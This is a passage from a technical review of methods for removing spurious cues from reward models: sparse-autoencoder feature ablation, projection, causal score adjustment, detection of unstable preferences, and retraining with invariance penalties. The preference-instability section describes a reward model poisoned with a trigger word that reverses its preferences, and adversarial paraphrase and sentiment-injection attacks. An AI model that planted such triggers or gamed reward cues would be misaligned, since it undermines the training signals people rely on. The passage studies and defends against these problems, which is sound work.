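| AllenAI-Base | 85.5 / 73.3 / 51.0 | 81.3 / 71.8 / 54.4 | 72.4 / 70.1 / 52.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 90.7 / 75.8 / 43.8 | 87.1 / 75.1 / 50.1 | 75.9 / 75.7 / 52.0 |
| Tulu | 91.9 / 73.8 / 33.9 | 86.4 / 73.6 / 44.2 | 54.2 / 63.4 / 62.3 |

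Hard accuracy rose in all five models, by 12.1 points on average, which Sun and colleagues describe as strong transfer. But Easy accuracy fell by 17.7 points on average, and overall accuracy fell in every model except URM.

Switching off the borrowed features in URM cut the gap between Easy and Hard from 30.2 points to 4.8 and lowered the Normal score by only 1.1 points. This was a better result than switching off URM's own features. URM is a further-trained version of Skywork-Reward, so the two models probably use these features in similar ways.

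Switching off the same features in Tulu raised Hard accuracy by 28.4 points, the largest gain, but lowered overall accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0%. Normal accuracy fell by more than ten points, so Tulu lost some of its ability to judge content. It also scored higher on Hard than on Easy, which indicates a mild preference for plainer responses. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu may use these features to judge clarity or structure. Two reward models can use the same feature differently, so a list of features found in one model needs to be tested on another before being relied on there.

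### Are sparse features necessary?

Sun and colleagues claim that breaking hidden states into sparse features is a prerequisite for effective debiasing. Their evidence is a comparison with a simpler edit based on the same paired responses. For each target layer $\ell$, they average the difference between the hidden states of the Markdown and plain-text responses, and then subtract this average while the reward model scores new responses:

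$$d_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\mathrm{Markdown}} - h_\ell^{\mathrm{plain}}\big], \qquad h_\ell' = h_\ell - d_\ell$$

Like Fein and colleagues' projection, this edit uses the difference of means, but it subtracts the same vector from every response, whereas a projection subtracts more from responses that extend further along the direction. Suppose Markdown responses have an average reading of 5 along the direction of $d_\ell$ and plain ones have an average of 1. Projection sets both to zero. Subtracting the average difference of 4 gives 1 and −3, so the gap between the formats is unchanged and plain responses now have a reading that ordinary text might never produce.

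Subtracting the same vector $d$ from every input to a linear score head would not change rankings, because it would lower every score by the same amount, $w^\top d$. Subtracting it in an earlier layer can change rankings, but only because the rest of the network is nonlinear, so the same shift can change different scores by different amounts.

Repeating the subtraction in several layers probably makes the shift too large. Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so much of the difference at one layer is still present at the next. If the same difference persists through three layers, subtracting it at each one removes it three times. The formula has no strength setting to compensate.

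The results are very poor. The last column is the sum of Easy and Hard accuracy, which would be 100 for a reward model whose scores did not depend on content.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy + Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 | 102.3 |
| QRM | 46.8 | 46.4 | 49.6 | 96.4 |
| URM | 20.3 | 54.2 | 80.9 | 101.2 |
| AllenAI-Base | 43.1 | 48.7 | 55.7 | 98.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 65.1 | 60.9 | 52.6 | 117.7 |
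| Tulu | 53.9 | 48.6 | 44.4 | 98.3 |

After the edit, Skywork-Reward chose the plainer response in about 80% of pairs with different styles, whether or not that response was correct. The edit had reversed the model's preference for elaborate style and removed nearly all of its ability to judge content. URM behaved the same way. QRM and Tulu scored close to chance on every split, and only AllenAI-Llama-8B kept a clear part of its ability to judge content.

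Sun and colleagues attribute this collapse to entanglement, meaning that the average difference contains information about content as well as format. That may be part of the cause, but an excessive shift would produce similar results even if the direction represented only Markdown. The experiment shows only that this particular subtraction fails at this strength, and Fein and colleagues' results are evidence that some other edits without sparse features can work. When they projected out the length, position and hedging directions together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. *HARVE* (2026) also removes several dense directions at once, from the score head's weights, and largely preserves accuracy on RM-Bench across eight reward models.

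### The nearest comparison with projection

No published experiment appears to compare SteerRM with projection on the same reward models, cue and benchmark. A fair test would project out the Markdown direction, both in SteerRM's layers and at the final hidden state, and tune the strength on separate data. It could then compare the two methods' gains on Hard at the same loss in Normal accuracy.

The closest evidence comes from *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways of turning a feature into a direction. Liu, Miao and colleagues train an SAE-style network on differences between the final hidden states of preferred and rejected responses, and use labels and rewritten responses to tie seven of its features to cues such as length, formatting and sycophancy. For each cue, they change the score head's weights along one direction, which amounts to projecting that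 direction out of the final hidden state at an adjustable strength.

One candidate direction is the feature's decoder vector $d_a$. The other is the covariance between the hidden state and the feature's activation:

$$C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a) \approx \sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(z_k, z_a)\, d_k$$

The approximation on the right holds if the features reconstruct $h$ well. In that case, $C_a$ combines the decoder vectors of all the features that rise and fall with the chosen one. The covariance direction is closely related to the difference of means, because if the feature could only be on or off, $C_a$ would point along the difference between the average hidden states with and without it.

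| Average gain over five reward models | Decoder vector | Covariance direction |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard | 0.5 points | 6.2 points |
| Pairs where people preferred the shorter, no more heavily formatted answer | 0.4 points | 15.7 points |
| JudgeBiasBench, a test of superficial cues | 0.6 points | 6.0 points |

Removing the decoder vector's direction barely helped. Most of the small gain on the Hard split came from one reward model, which improved by 2.3 points, while the other four changed by 0.2 points or less. This suggests that the information behind a cue is spread over many features by the final layer, so removing one feature's direction leaves most of it in place.

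The result does not carry over directly to SteerRM. Changing the head along $d_a$ penalises every hidden state that extends along $d_a$, whereas setting $z_a$ to zero affects only those in which the feature is active. SteerRM also switches off ten features rather than one, in layers where a feature may respond to little more than a pair of asterisks. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that sparse features are a prerequisite, because a dense direction worked far better than a sparse one.

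### Steering language models with sparse features

The same debate began earlier with ordinary language models, where the aim is usually to add a concept to the text rather than remove a cue from a score. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested a range of methods on two Gemma 2 models. For each of two layers per model, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features. They measured how well each method detected a concept in a text and how well it made the language model include the concept in its answers. The difference-of-means method used 144 labelled examples per concept.

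For the second task, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

| Method | Detecting a concept (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
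| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference of means beat the SAE features on both tasks. Fein and colleagues say they used it because it detects concepts well. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples made them almost as good at detection but no better at steering, which is another sign that a feature can track a concept closely without controlling how the network uses it. Every method that edited activations with a fixed direction, including the difference of means, did much worse than a simple prompt.

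Later work disputes how much of this result is due to SAEs themselves and how much is due to the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that most of the gap closes when researchers choose features by their influence on the model's output. It also reports that the inputs that activate a feature are a poor predictor of how useful the feature is for steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen also obtained much better results, close to those of LoRA though still behind prompting. They matched features to the tags that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. They also filtered features by influence on the output, but removing this filter made little difference, so matching features to reliable human labels was apparently enough. However, their test was more favourable to SAEs than *AxBench*'s, because it covered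 only concepts they had already matched well to a feature.

These findings matter for SteerRM because it selects features by how they respond to Markdown in the input, without checking their effect on the reward model's score. Its paired responses are a form of reliable labelling, which may explain why the method works as well as it does. But *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that using only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. An SAE often splits a concept among several features, and features whose directions are close to that of a trained classifier can steer about as well as the top-scoring ones. If the Markdown cue is split in this way, part of it would survive the removal of ten features, which may be one reason most of the gap between Easy and Hard remains.

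Choosing features by their effect is easier in a reward model than in a language model that writes text, because a reward model outputs a single number. Researchers could switch off each promising feature in turn and measure how much the score gap between the Markdown and plain versions of the same answer shrinks. They could then leave on any feature whose removal also narrows the score gap between correct and incorrect answers in the same style. A check like this on Tulu might have caught the harmful features borrowed from Skywork-Reward.

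## Averaging over feature values and correcting unstable scores

Switching off a feature sets it to zero, which may not be a neutral value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a component of a network, and lists the component's average activation and its activation on another input as common alternatives. Causal Reward Adjustment, which Song and colleagues published in August 2025, tries several values of a feature and averages the resulting scores. A method from May 2026 learns from SAE features how much to raise or lower the score, and leaves the network's activations unchanged.

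### Scoring a solution step by step

Process reward models need more detailed training data than reward models that score only the finished response. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that solutions in two common test sets average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, so labelling each step takes several times as much work as labelling each answer.

Song and colleagues used two seven-billion-parameter process reward models. Math-Shepherd-PRM learned from automatic labels, which rate a step by its potential to lead to the correct answer when a language model continues from it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM learned to locate the first wrong step.

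The scores guide a beam search. The policy writes several candidates for the next step, the process reward model scores them, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions before repeating. Song and colleagues usually kept four. The search never returns to a discarded solution, so a single inflated score can eliminate the correct one early. In one problem, the goal was to find the diagonal of a square with the same perimeter as a certain triangle. A candidate step used the triangle's area as its perimeter and scored 0.813, and the search ended with $4\sqrt{6}$ instead of the correct $6\sqrt{2}$. Song and colleagues found highly scored mistakes like this in 49.5% of failed cases.

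### Confounding and the backdoor formula

Song and colleagues attribute these mistakes to confounding. Suppose that a drug has no effect, but doctors give it mostly to young patients, who recover more often. With or without the drug, 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones recover. If 90% of treated patients and 10% of untreated ones are young, the recovery rates are 76% with the drug and 44% without it. Age is a confounder because it influences both the treatment and the outcome.

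The backdoor formula corrects for this by giving both groups the same mix of ages:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X=x)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x, Z=z]\; P(Z=z)$$

$X$ is the treatment, $Y$ the outcome and $Z$ the confounder, and $\mathrm{do}(X=x)$ means that someone sets the treatment to $x$ rather than observing it. The formula weights each age group by its share of all patients, $P(Z=z)$, whereas a simple average would use its share of the patients who received that treatment, $P(Z=z \mid X=x)$. If half of all patients are young, the adjusted recovery rate is 60% with or without the drug.

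In Song and colleagues' version, $X$ is the reasoning, $Y$ is its score, and $Z$ is a property unrelated to correctness, such as a stock phrase or the length of a step. They argue that such properties influence both how a step is written and how annotators label it, so the process reward model learns to reward them. Averaging over the possible values of $Z$ should leave only the effect of the reasoning on the score.

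### Averaging over a feature's values

The algorithm uses the SAE features selected by the t-test in place of $Z$. For a single feature, it works as follows:

1. Collect the feature's activations on all the reasoning steps in a dataset and sort them into bins. Each bin's weight is its share of the steps.
2. For a new step, set the feature to the midpoint of one bin and leave the other features alone.
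3. Decode the features into a hidden state and let the process reward model compute a score from it.
4. Repeat this for every bin and take the weighted average of the scores.

If bin $i$ has midpoint $m_i$ and contains $n_i$ of the $N$ steps, the adjusted score is

$$R_{\mathrm{CRA}}(x) = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\, R(x;\, z=m_i)$$

Suppose a feature's activations run from 0 to 4, with 75% of steps in the lower half and 25% in the upper half. The midpoints are 1 and 3. If each unit of activation raises the score by 0.1, the method could reorder two steps like this:

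| Step | Activation | Original score | Score at 1 | Score at 3 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3.6 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Correct | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The averaging isn't needed in this example. Setting the feature once to its average of 1.5 would also give 0.65 and 0.80. Setting it to zero would give 0.50 and 0.65, which keeps the correct step ahead by the same 0.15. Any fixed value gives the same ranking when the feature adds the same amount to every step's score. Averaging can produce a different ranking only if the feature's effect depends on the rest of the step.

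In a real network, the value that replaces an activation can matter. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from the replacement: it deletes information, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, with sentences that it had to complete with the right name. For each component, they searched for the replacement constant that did the least damage. For the median component, this constant caused only 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the average activation, so most of the harm from zeroing came from the inserted value.

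Those components were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Zero is a more natural value for a sparse feature, which is inactive on most tokens. But Song and colleagues' dictionaries have thousands of features active at once, so they have more reason than Sun and colleagues to avoid zero.

Extending the average to several features is hard. Song and colleagues' formula sets every selected feature to the same value, even though one feature may range from 0 to 4 and another from 0 to 40. Averaging over every combination of values would keep each feature within its own range, but ten features with ten bins each would require ten billion scores for a single step.

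### Accuracy in beam search

Song and colleagues tested three policies with both process reward models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after the adjustment, with four partial solutions kept at a time.

| Policy | Process reward model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Math-Shepherd | 40.1 → 43.7 | 55.1 → 58.0 |
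| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 46.6 → 48.6 | 60.9 → 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Shepherd | 77.0 → 80.3 | 96.8 → 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 78.1 → 80.6 | 96.5 → 97.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Math-Shepherd | 48.3 → 51.7 | 78.1 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 53.9 → 56.4 | 80.1 → 82.1 |
| **Average** | | **57.3 → 60.2** | **77.9 → 79.5** |

Accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons, and did so again when the search kept only two partial solutions. The gains are small compared with the problem. If highly scored mistakes account for half of the failures on MATH, they lower accuracy by about 21 points, and the adjustment recovers 2.9 points.

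The scores of wrong, highly scored steps also fell by just 0.04 or so on average, which can reverse only close rankings. Some scores changed much more. In the problem about the square, the wrong step's score fell from 0.813 to 0.618, and the search found the correct answer.

Applying the same decoding and averaging to randomly chosen features barely changed the scores, so neither reconstruction error nor averaging alone explains the result. The experiment does not show that averaging over feature values works better than setting the same features to zero or to their mean.

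### Why the feature is not a confounder

According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, the backdoor formula removes confounding only if the adjustment variables block every backdoor path between treatment and outcome, and none of them is an effect of the treatment. Age meets the second condition because a drug cannot change a patient's age. An SAE feature does not meet it, because the process reward model computes the feature's activation from the text of the step. Song and colleagues' causal diagram shows a property that exists before the text, but their algorithm changes an activation computed from the text.

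A variable on the path from cause to effect is a mediator. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) use this interpretation in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They find individual neurons whose activations correlate with length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words copied from the prompt. They then fix those neurons at their median activations $m^*$ and compare two responses:

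$$R(x_1, m^*) - R(x_2, m^*)$$

This difference is called a controlled direct effect because it leaves out any influence that passes through the fixed neurons. Shinoda and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero and copying one response's activations into the other, but using the median worked best on their benchmarks.

Adjusting for a confounder removes a misleading association, but fixing a mediator removes some of the text's actual influence on the score. If a feature responds both to a stock phrase and to a valid logical connection, fixing the feature removes the influence that both have through it. Causal Reward Adjustment is best understood as averaging over several fixed values of a mediator, and the backdoor formula does not guarantee that this recovers the true reward.

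Fixing neurons at their medians had little effect on style bias. On RM-Bench, it raised the Hard accuracy of one reward model, GRM, from 45.7% to 47.6% and lowered Easy accuracy from 86.7% to 86.2%. Hard accuracy for a second model, FsfairX, fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. A simple length penalty raised FsfairX's Hard accuracy to 59.6% but lowered its Easy accuracy from 88.4% to 82.4%. Fixing neurons avoided that loss of Easy accuracy in FsfairX but did not improve Hard accuracy, although Shinoda and colleagues present their method as avoiding the trade-off between the two. The method changed only 0.085% of FsfairX's neurons, compared with 1.7% of GRM's.

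Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, identify another difficulty, which is that no dataset contains the same text as both polite and rude, because an email's text determines whether it is polite. Estimating how politeness affects replies, however, requires polite and rude emails that are otherwise comparable. They therefore learn a summary of each email that keeps the other properties affecting replies and discards information that only reveals politeness. Song and colleagues get around the missing data by changing the activation directly. This shows how the network responds to an artificial activation, but not how an annotator would have labelled a different text.

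The proposed source of the confounding is also doubtful. Math-Shepherd's labels come from an automatic procedure, so human annotators' stylistic preferences cannot have biased them directly. Yet the adjustment helped Math-Shepherd more, with a gain of 3.4 points on MATH compared with 2.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Automatic labels can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to style, since a wrong step can receive a good label if the language model that continues from it happens to correct the mistake.

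Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's sensitivity to style in *Reward Under Attack*. Rephrasing a solution or changing its verbosity usually moved the score by less than 0.1. The adjustment's average change of 0.04 is compatible with a small style effect. However, the score often stayed high when they paired a solution with an unrelated question, and the model failed to detect many false assumptions inserted into the reasoning. These failures are a larger problem than sensitivity to style, and removing stylistic features will not make the model check the reasoning.

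### Correctness in the selection labels

The gains may also come from extra supervision. The labels used in the t-test mark steps that are wrong but highly scored, so they contain information about correctness that the process reward model did not use. A feature that is active on these steps and raises their scores could equally represent a stylistic cue or a type of problem on which the model often makes mistakes. Fixing either one would lower the scores of the labelled mistakes.

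A useful control would be to train a small classifier on the same labels and subtract its output from the score. If this improved the beam search just as much, the causal interpretation would not be needed to explain the improvement. The random-feature control cannot test this because it does not use the labels.

Two of the published examples also raise doubts about the labels. Song and colleagues criticise one solution for calling a hyperbola's asymptotes perpendicular, but that claim does not appear in the solution printed in their figure, which correctly finds a distance of $2\sqrt{5}$ between the foci. They criticise another for a missing minus sign, but the printed solution includes the sign and reaches the correct answer, −256. The mistakes may have been made in preparing the figure rather than in the training labels.

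### Scores that change when the meaning does not

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts from a different failure. A reward model prefers the better response in a pair, someone changes the pair without changing which response is better, and the reward model now prefers the worse one. The study uses three kinds of change:

- **Paraphrase.** GPT-4o rewords the parts of both responses that most affect their scores, and repeats this until the preference reverses or it runs out of attempts.
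- **Injected sentiment.** The better response gains a sentence warning that it may be unreliable, and the worse one gains a sentence praising it.
- **Planted trigger.** A particular word in the prompt reverses the preferences of a reward model whose training data someone had deliberately poisoned.

The researchers tested four reward models, including Skywork-Llama-8B from the projection experiments and one poisoned model. They took 2,312 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and built more from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the harmlessness data, paraphrasing reversed 31% to 53% of initially correct preferences, and injected sentiment reversed 27% to 76%. The trigger reversed 92.5% in the poisoned model.

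Injecting sentiment into a response may change its meaning. A response that warns readers not to trust it is less useful than the same response without the warning, so a lower score may be partly justified.

The TruthfulQA results cover an unusual selection of pairs. The experiments keep only pairs that the reward model ranked correctly at first, which excludes most of the data for three of the four models. These three initially agreed with the labels on only 14% to 28% of pairs, far below chance. Some of the labels may be mistaken, because the study labelled a generated answer as wrong when its wording scored poorly against a reference answer.

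### Detecting an unstable judgement

To detect unstable pairs, the researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 12 of each reward model. They averaged each feature's activation over a response's tokens and took the absolute difference between the two responses' averages. A small classifier used these differences to distinguish original pairs from changed pairs whose preference had reversed. The table shows the percentage accuracy of this classifier and of one that used raw hidden states. Ranges cover the four reward models, and only the poisoned model has a trigger.

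| Data | Change | Raw hidden states | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Paraphrase | 51–56 | 92–95 |
| Harmlessness | Injected sentiment | 69–79 | 94–98 |
| Harmlessness | Trigger | 54 | 93 |
| TruthfulQA | Paraphrase | 68–82 | 79–96 |
| TruthfulQA | Injected sentiment | 97–98 | 99–100 |
| TruthfulQA | Trigger | 89 | 99 |

An error rate of 5% would still produce many false alarms if unstable pairs were rare. Suppose that 1% of pairs are unstable and the classifier misclassifies 5% of each kind. Among 10,000 pairs, it would flag 95 unstable pairs and 495 stable ones, so about five in six alarms would be false.

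The classifier may also be detecting the change in the text rather than the instability. It never had to distinguish paraphrases that reversed a preference from paraphrases that did not, so it could have succeeded by recognising GPT-4o's wording. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, accuracy for Skywork-Llama-8B fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. With new warnings and endorsements, it fell from 93.9% to 83.1%.

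The researchers attribute the advantage of SAE features to their sparsity, but averaging over tokens could also explain it. If a raw activation is 1 on one token and −1 on another, it averages to zero. An SAE separates positive from negative activations on each token before the averaging, so it can preserve both. The study's other baselines also use averaged hidden states, so they have the same disadvantage.

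### Correcting the score

The study tests two corrections, and neither needs the classifier. The first finds the 200 features whose average activations rise most from original to changed responses, then suppresses them whenever the reward model scores a response. For the main results, it multiplies their activations by −0.001, which practically switches them off.

The second leaves the hidden state unchanged and adds a learned correction to the score:

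$$r' = r + v^\top\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(z) + b$$

$z$ contains the response's average feature activations, LayerNorm rescales them, and the weights $v$ and constant $b$ are learned. For changed pairs, the training loss is zero only when the better response scores at least one point higher than the other. If it scores 0.4 lower, the correction must raise its relative score by at least 1.4 to bring the loss to zero. A second loss term penalises any correction to the original pairs.

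The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each method gives the right preference, averaged over the reward models. Before correction, the figure would be 0 for changed pairs and 100 for original pairs, because the researchers selected the pairs that way.

| Data | Change | Suppression: changed pairs | Suppression: original pairs | Learned correction: changed pairs | Learned correction: original pairs |
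|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Paraphrase | 33.6 | 84.9 | 36.4 | 92.7 |
| Harmlessness | Injected sentiment | 43.9 | 83.2 | 92.1 | 93.1 |
| Harmlessness | Trigger | 95.1 | 95.6 | 21.3 | 97.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Paraphrase | 32.8 | 83.5 | 67.1 | 98.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Injected sentiment | 29.9 | 81.6 | 96.2 | 98.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Trigger | 95.5 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 99.5 |

The learned correction works well against injected sentiment, and suppression works well against the trigger, but neither restores half of the preferences that paraphrasing reversed on the harmlessness data. Paraphrases change many words slightly, so they leave no small set of features to suppress. In the poisoned model, suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8% of these preferences, and suppressing the selected features restored 35.4%. Selection mattered for the trigger, where suppressing random features restored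 14.1% of the reversed preferences and suppressing the selected ones restored 95.1%.

Suppression can badly damage other abilities. It lowered the RewardBench 2 accuracy of a four-billion-parameter Skywork model from 83.0% to between 58% and 60%. Mathematics accuracy fell from 73% to between 31% and 37%, while safety accuracy stayed at about 92%. The SAE was trained only on Anthropic's conversation data, so it probably reconstructed hidden states poorly on mathematics. With the learned correction, which does not replace hidden states with reconstructions, the same model's RewardBench 2 accuracy stayed between 82.6% and 84.3%.

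Much of the learned correction's success comes from its training labels rather than from the SAE. The same kind of correction trained on the poisoned model's raw hidden states restored 74.9% of preferences reversed by injected sentiment on the harmlessness data, compared with 92.0% using SAE features. The SAE version also transfers only partly to changes it wasn't trained on. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it restored 81.3% of preferences when the injected sentences came from the set used in training and 68.7% when they were new. It restored 17.8% against paraphrases written by Claude.

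## Removing cues by changing feature weights or retraining

Projections, ablations and score corrections all start from a finished reward model. A developer who is willing to train a new one can design it with easily reweighted features, drop misleading pairs from its training data, or penalise it during training for relying on a cue. Retraining could in principle achieve more than an edit, which only suppresses the cue, because preventing the model from relying on the cue during training can push it to learn better evidence of quality.

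### A score built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of SAE features. They first trained an SAE on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence in order to capture the meaning of whole sentences. They then discarded all later layers, froze the SAE's encoder and attached a linear score head to the feature activations. Finally, they trained the head and the remaining layers on preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The score is

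$$r = \sum_j w_j z_j$$

where $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the response's last token and $w_j$ is its learned weight. The largest version has 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any response.

Multiplying a feature's weight $w_j$ by $c$ changes the score by $(c-1)\,w_j z_j$, where $z_j$ is the feature's activation. Setting $c$ to zero removes the feature from the score without changing the scores of responses in which it is inactive. SARM never decodes its features back into a hidden state, so it avoids the reconstruction error that SteerRM introduces.

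To test this control, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most strongly associated with safe responses, multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored RewardBench 2. The preferred responses to safety prompts scored clearly higher, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. However, those other scores combine the rejected responses to safety prompts with every response to other prompts, so a rise in the scores of unsafe responses could go unnoticed. Such a rise would offset some of the benefit. They do not report accuracy after the change. They also strengthened a desirable feature, so the experiment does not show that lowering a weight removes a spurious cue.

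The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork reward model with nearly twice as many parameters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a randomly initialised layer, the score fell to 68.4. Nearly half of that 5.2-point drop comes from Ties, the benchmark's smallest domain. They did not test a plain score head on the same middle layer, which would show whether using features reduces accuracy.

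Layer choice mattered more than dictionary size. In a smaller SARM, moving the SAE from layer 14 to layer 7 lowered the score from 62.5 to 36.2. Early layers may be good for finding Markdown, but they contain too little information about quality to support a score. Zhang and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and trained no policy against it, although they describe SARM's results as superior alignment performance.

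SparseRM (2025) trains only a small score head on SAE directions that help predict preferences. Spurious cues can also predict preferences, so selecting directions this way does not by itself exclude them.

### Using features to clean the training data

*SAFER* uses features to decide which preference pairs to change before training a new reward model. It starts with 32 safety-related features from an existing reward model and gives each pair a score:

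$$s = \frac{\Phi(y_c)}{n_c} - \frac{\Phi(y_r)}{n_r}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the total activation of features linked to safe behaviour minus the total activation of features linked to unsafe behaviour. $n_c$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. A low score suggests that the annotator chose the less safe response. In one published example, the chosen response explains how to use someone's personal information without getting caught, and the rejected one advises against it.

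The researchers trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs. They dropped the lowest-scoring pairs to improve safety and, in a separate test, reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs to reduce it. The table gives percentage accuracy on the Safety and Chat sections of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

| Training data | 1B: Safety | 1B: Chat | 3B: Safety | 3B: Chat |
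|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Lowest-scoring 4% dropped | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Random 4% dropped | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Highest-scoring 5% reversed | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Random 5% reversed | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |

Reversing the labels of just 0.5% of the pairs, about 500, sharply reduced the smaller model's safety accuracy, to 83.1%, but hardly changed its chat accuracy. The features can therefore be used to find pairs that teach the model safety.

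The gains from dropping pairs are much smaller, at 1.9 and 1.6 points. Dropping random pairs gave the smaller model a safety accuracy between 91.2% and 93.0%, depending on how many were dropped, so its gain is not far outside the range of chance. Correctly labelled pairs can also have low scores. When a user asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, the chosen response gave writing advice and the rejected one refused to help with poisoning. This pair has a negative score on one safety feature, but dropping it would remove a useful example of an unnecessary refusal.

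The same procedure could target formatting or length by dropping pairs in which the chosen response differs from the rejected one mainly on features for that cue. *SAFER* tests the procedure only on safety and trains no policies.

### Separate heads for quality and length

ODIN, published in 2024, was an early method for removing the length cue during training. As *Beyond Reward Hacking* describes it, ODIN gives the reward model two linear heads, one for quality and one for length, and uses only the quality head to train a policy. The length head can absorb the preference for long answers. The only label ODIN needs is a token count. Like the head left by a projection, the quality head is a single weight vector, but training has also adapted the layers below it.

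ODIN penalises the Pearson correlation between reward and response length. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that Pearson correlation detects only linear relationships. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens receive rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero even though length completely determines the reward.

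### Equal score distributions

*Beyond Reward Hacking*, first released in January 2025, aims for counterfactual invariance, which means that a response's score would stay the same if only the cue changed. Enforcing this directly would require a version of each response with a different value of the cue, and it is hard to turn a 100-token answer into an equivalent 50-token one. The method instead requires scores to be statistically independent of the cue, which follows from invariance under the paper's causal assumptions. It sorts responses into bins by the value of the cue and penalises differences between the bins' score distributions:

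$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many functions of the score, so it can detect differences in the distributions' shape as well as in their mean. It would detect the relationship in the three-length example. The method needs the cue's value, such as a token count or a demographic category, for every response.

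Independence is too strict a requirement when longer answers in the data really are better on average, because the penalty then discourages accurate scores. A conditional version therefore applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, so chosen responses can score higher overall even if they are also longer. The method of He and colleagues, which erases a concept within each group, follows the same reasoning.

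The paper tests both versions of the penalty by training policies. For the sycophancy test, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the rest. They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt from each trained policy. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional penalty. A prompt for which 49 responses contained the phrase would not count, so this measure can miss frequent use of the phrase. The users in these prompts always suggested the correct answer, so the experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase but doesn't test whether it reduces agreement with false claims.

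To test for length bias, the researchers trained policies against 60 versions of the causal reward model and compared them with 56 policies from ordinary training, most of which used a length penalty. The policies trained against causal reward models had higher win rates against the starting policy. Reward models with stronger regularisation also placed shorter responses higher when ranking 50 responses to the same prompt.

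A third experiment trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative. In the training data, every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The researchers then measured how far a mention of the concept pushed the policy toward one label, with zero meaning no bias. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, followed by the size of the bias, both averaged over three concepts per dataset.

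| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1 / 13.9 | 97.7 / 3.8 | 98.6 / 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9 / 18.2 | 88.0 / 11.7 | 57.6 / 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0 / 9.9 | 65.3 / 2.3 | 82.4 / 1.8 |

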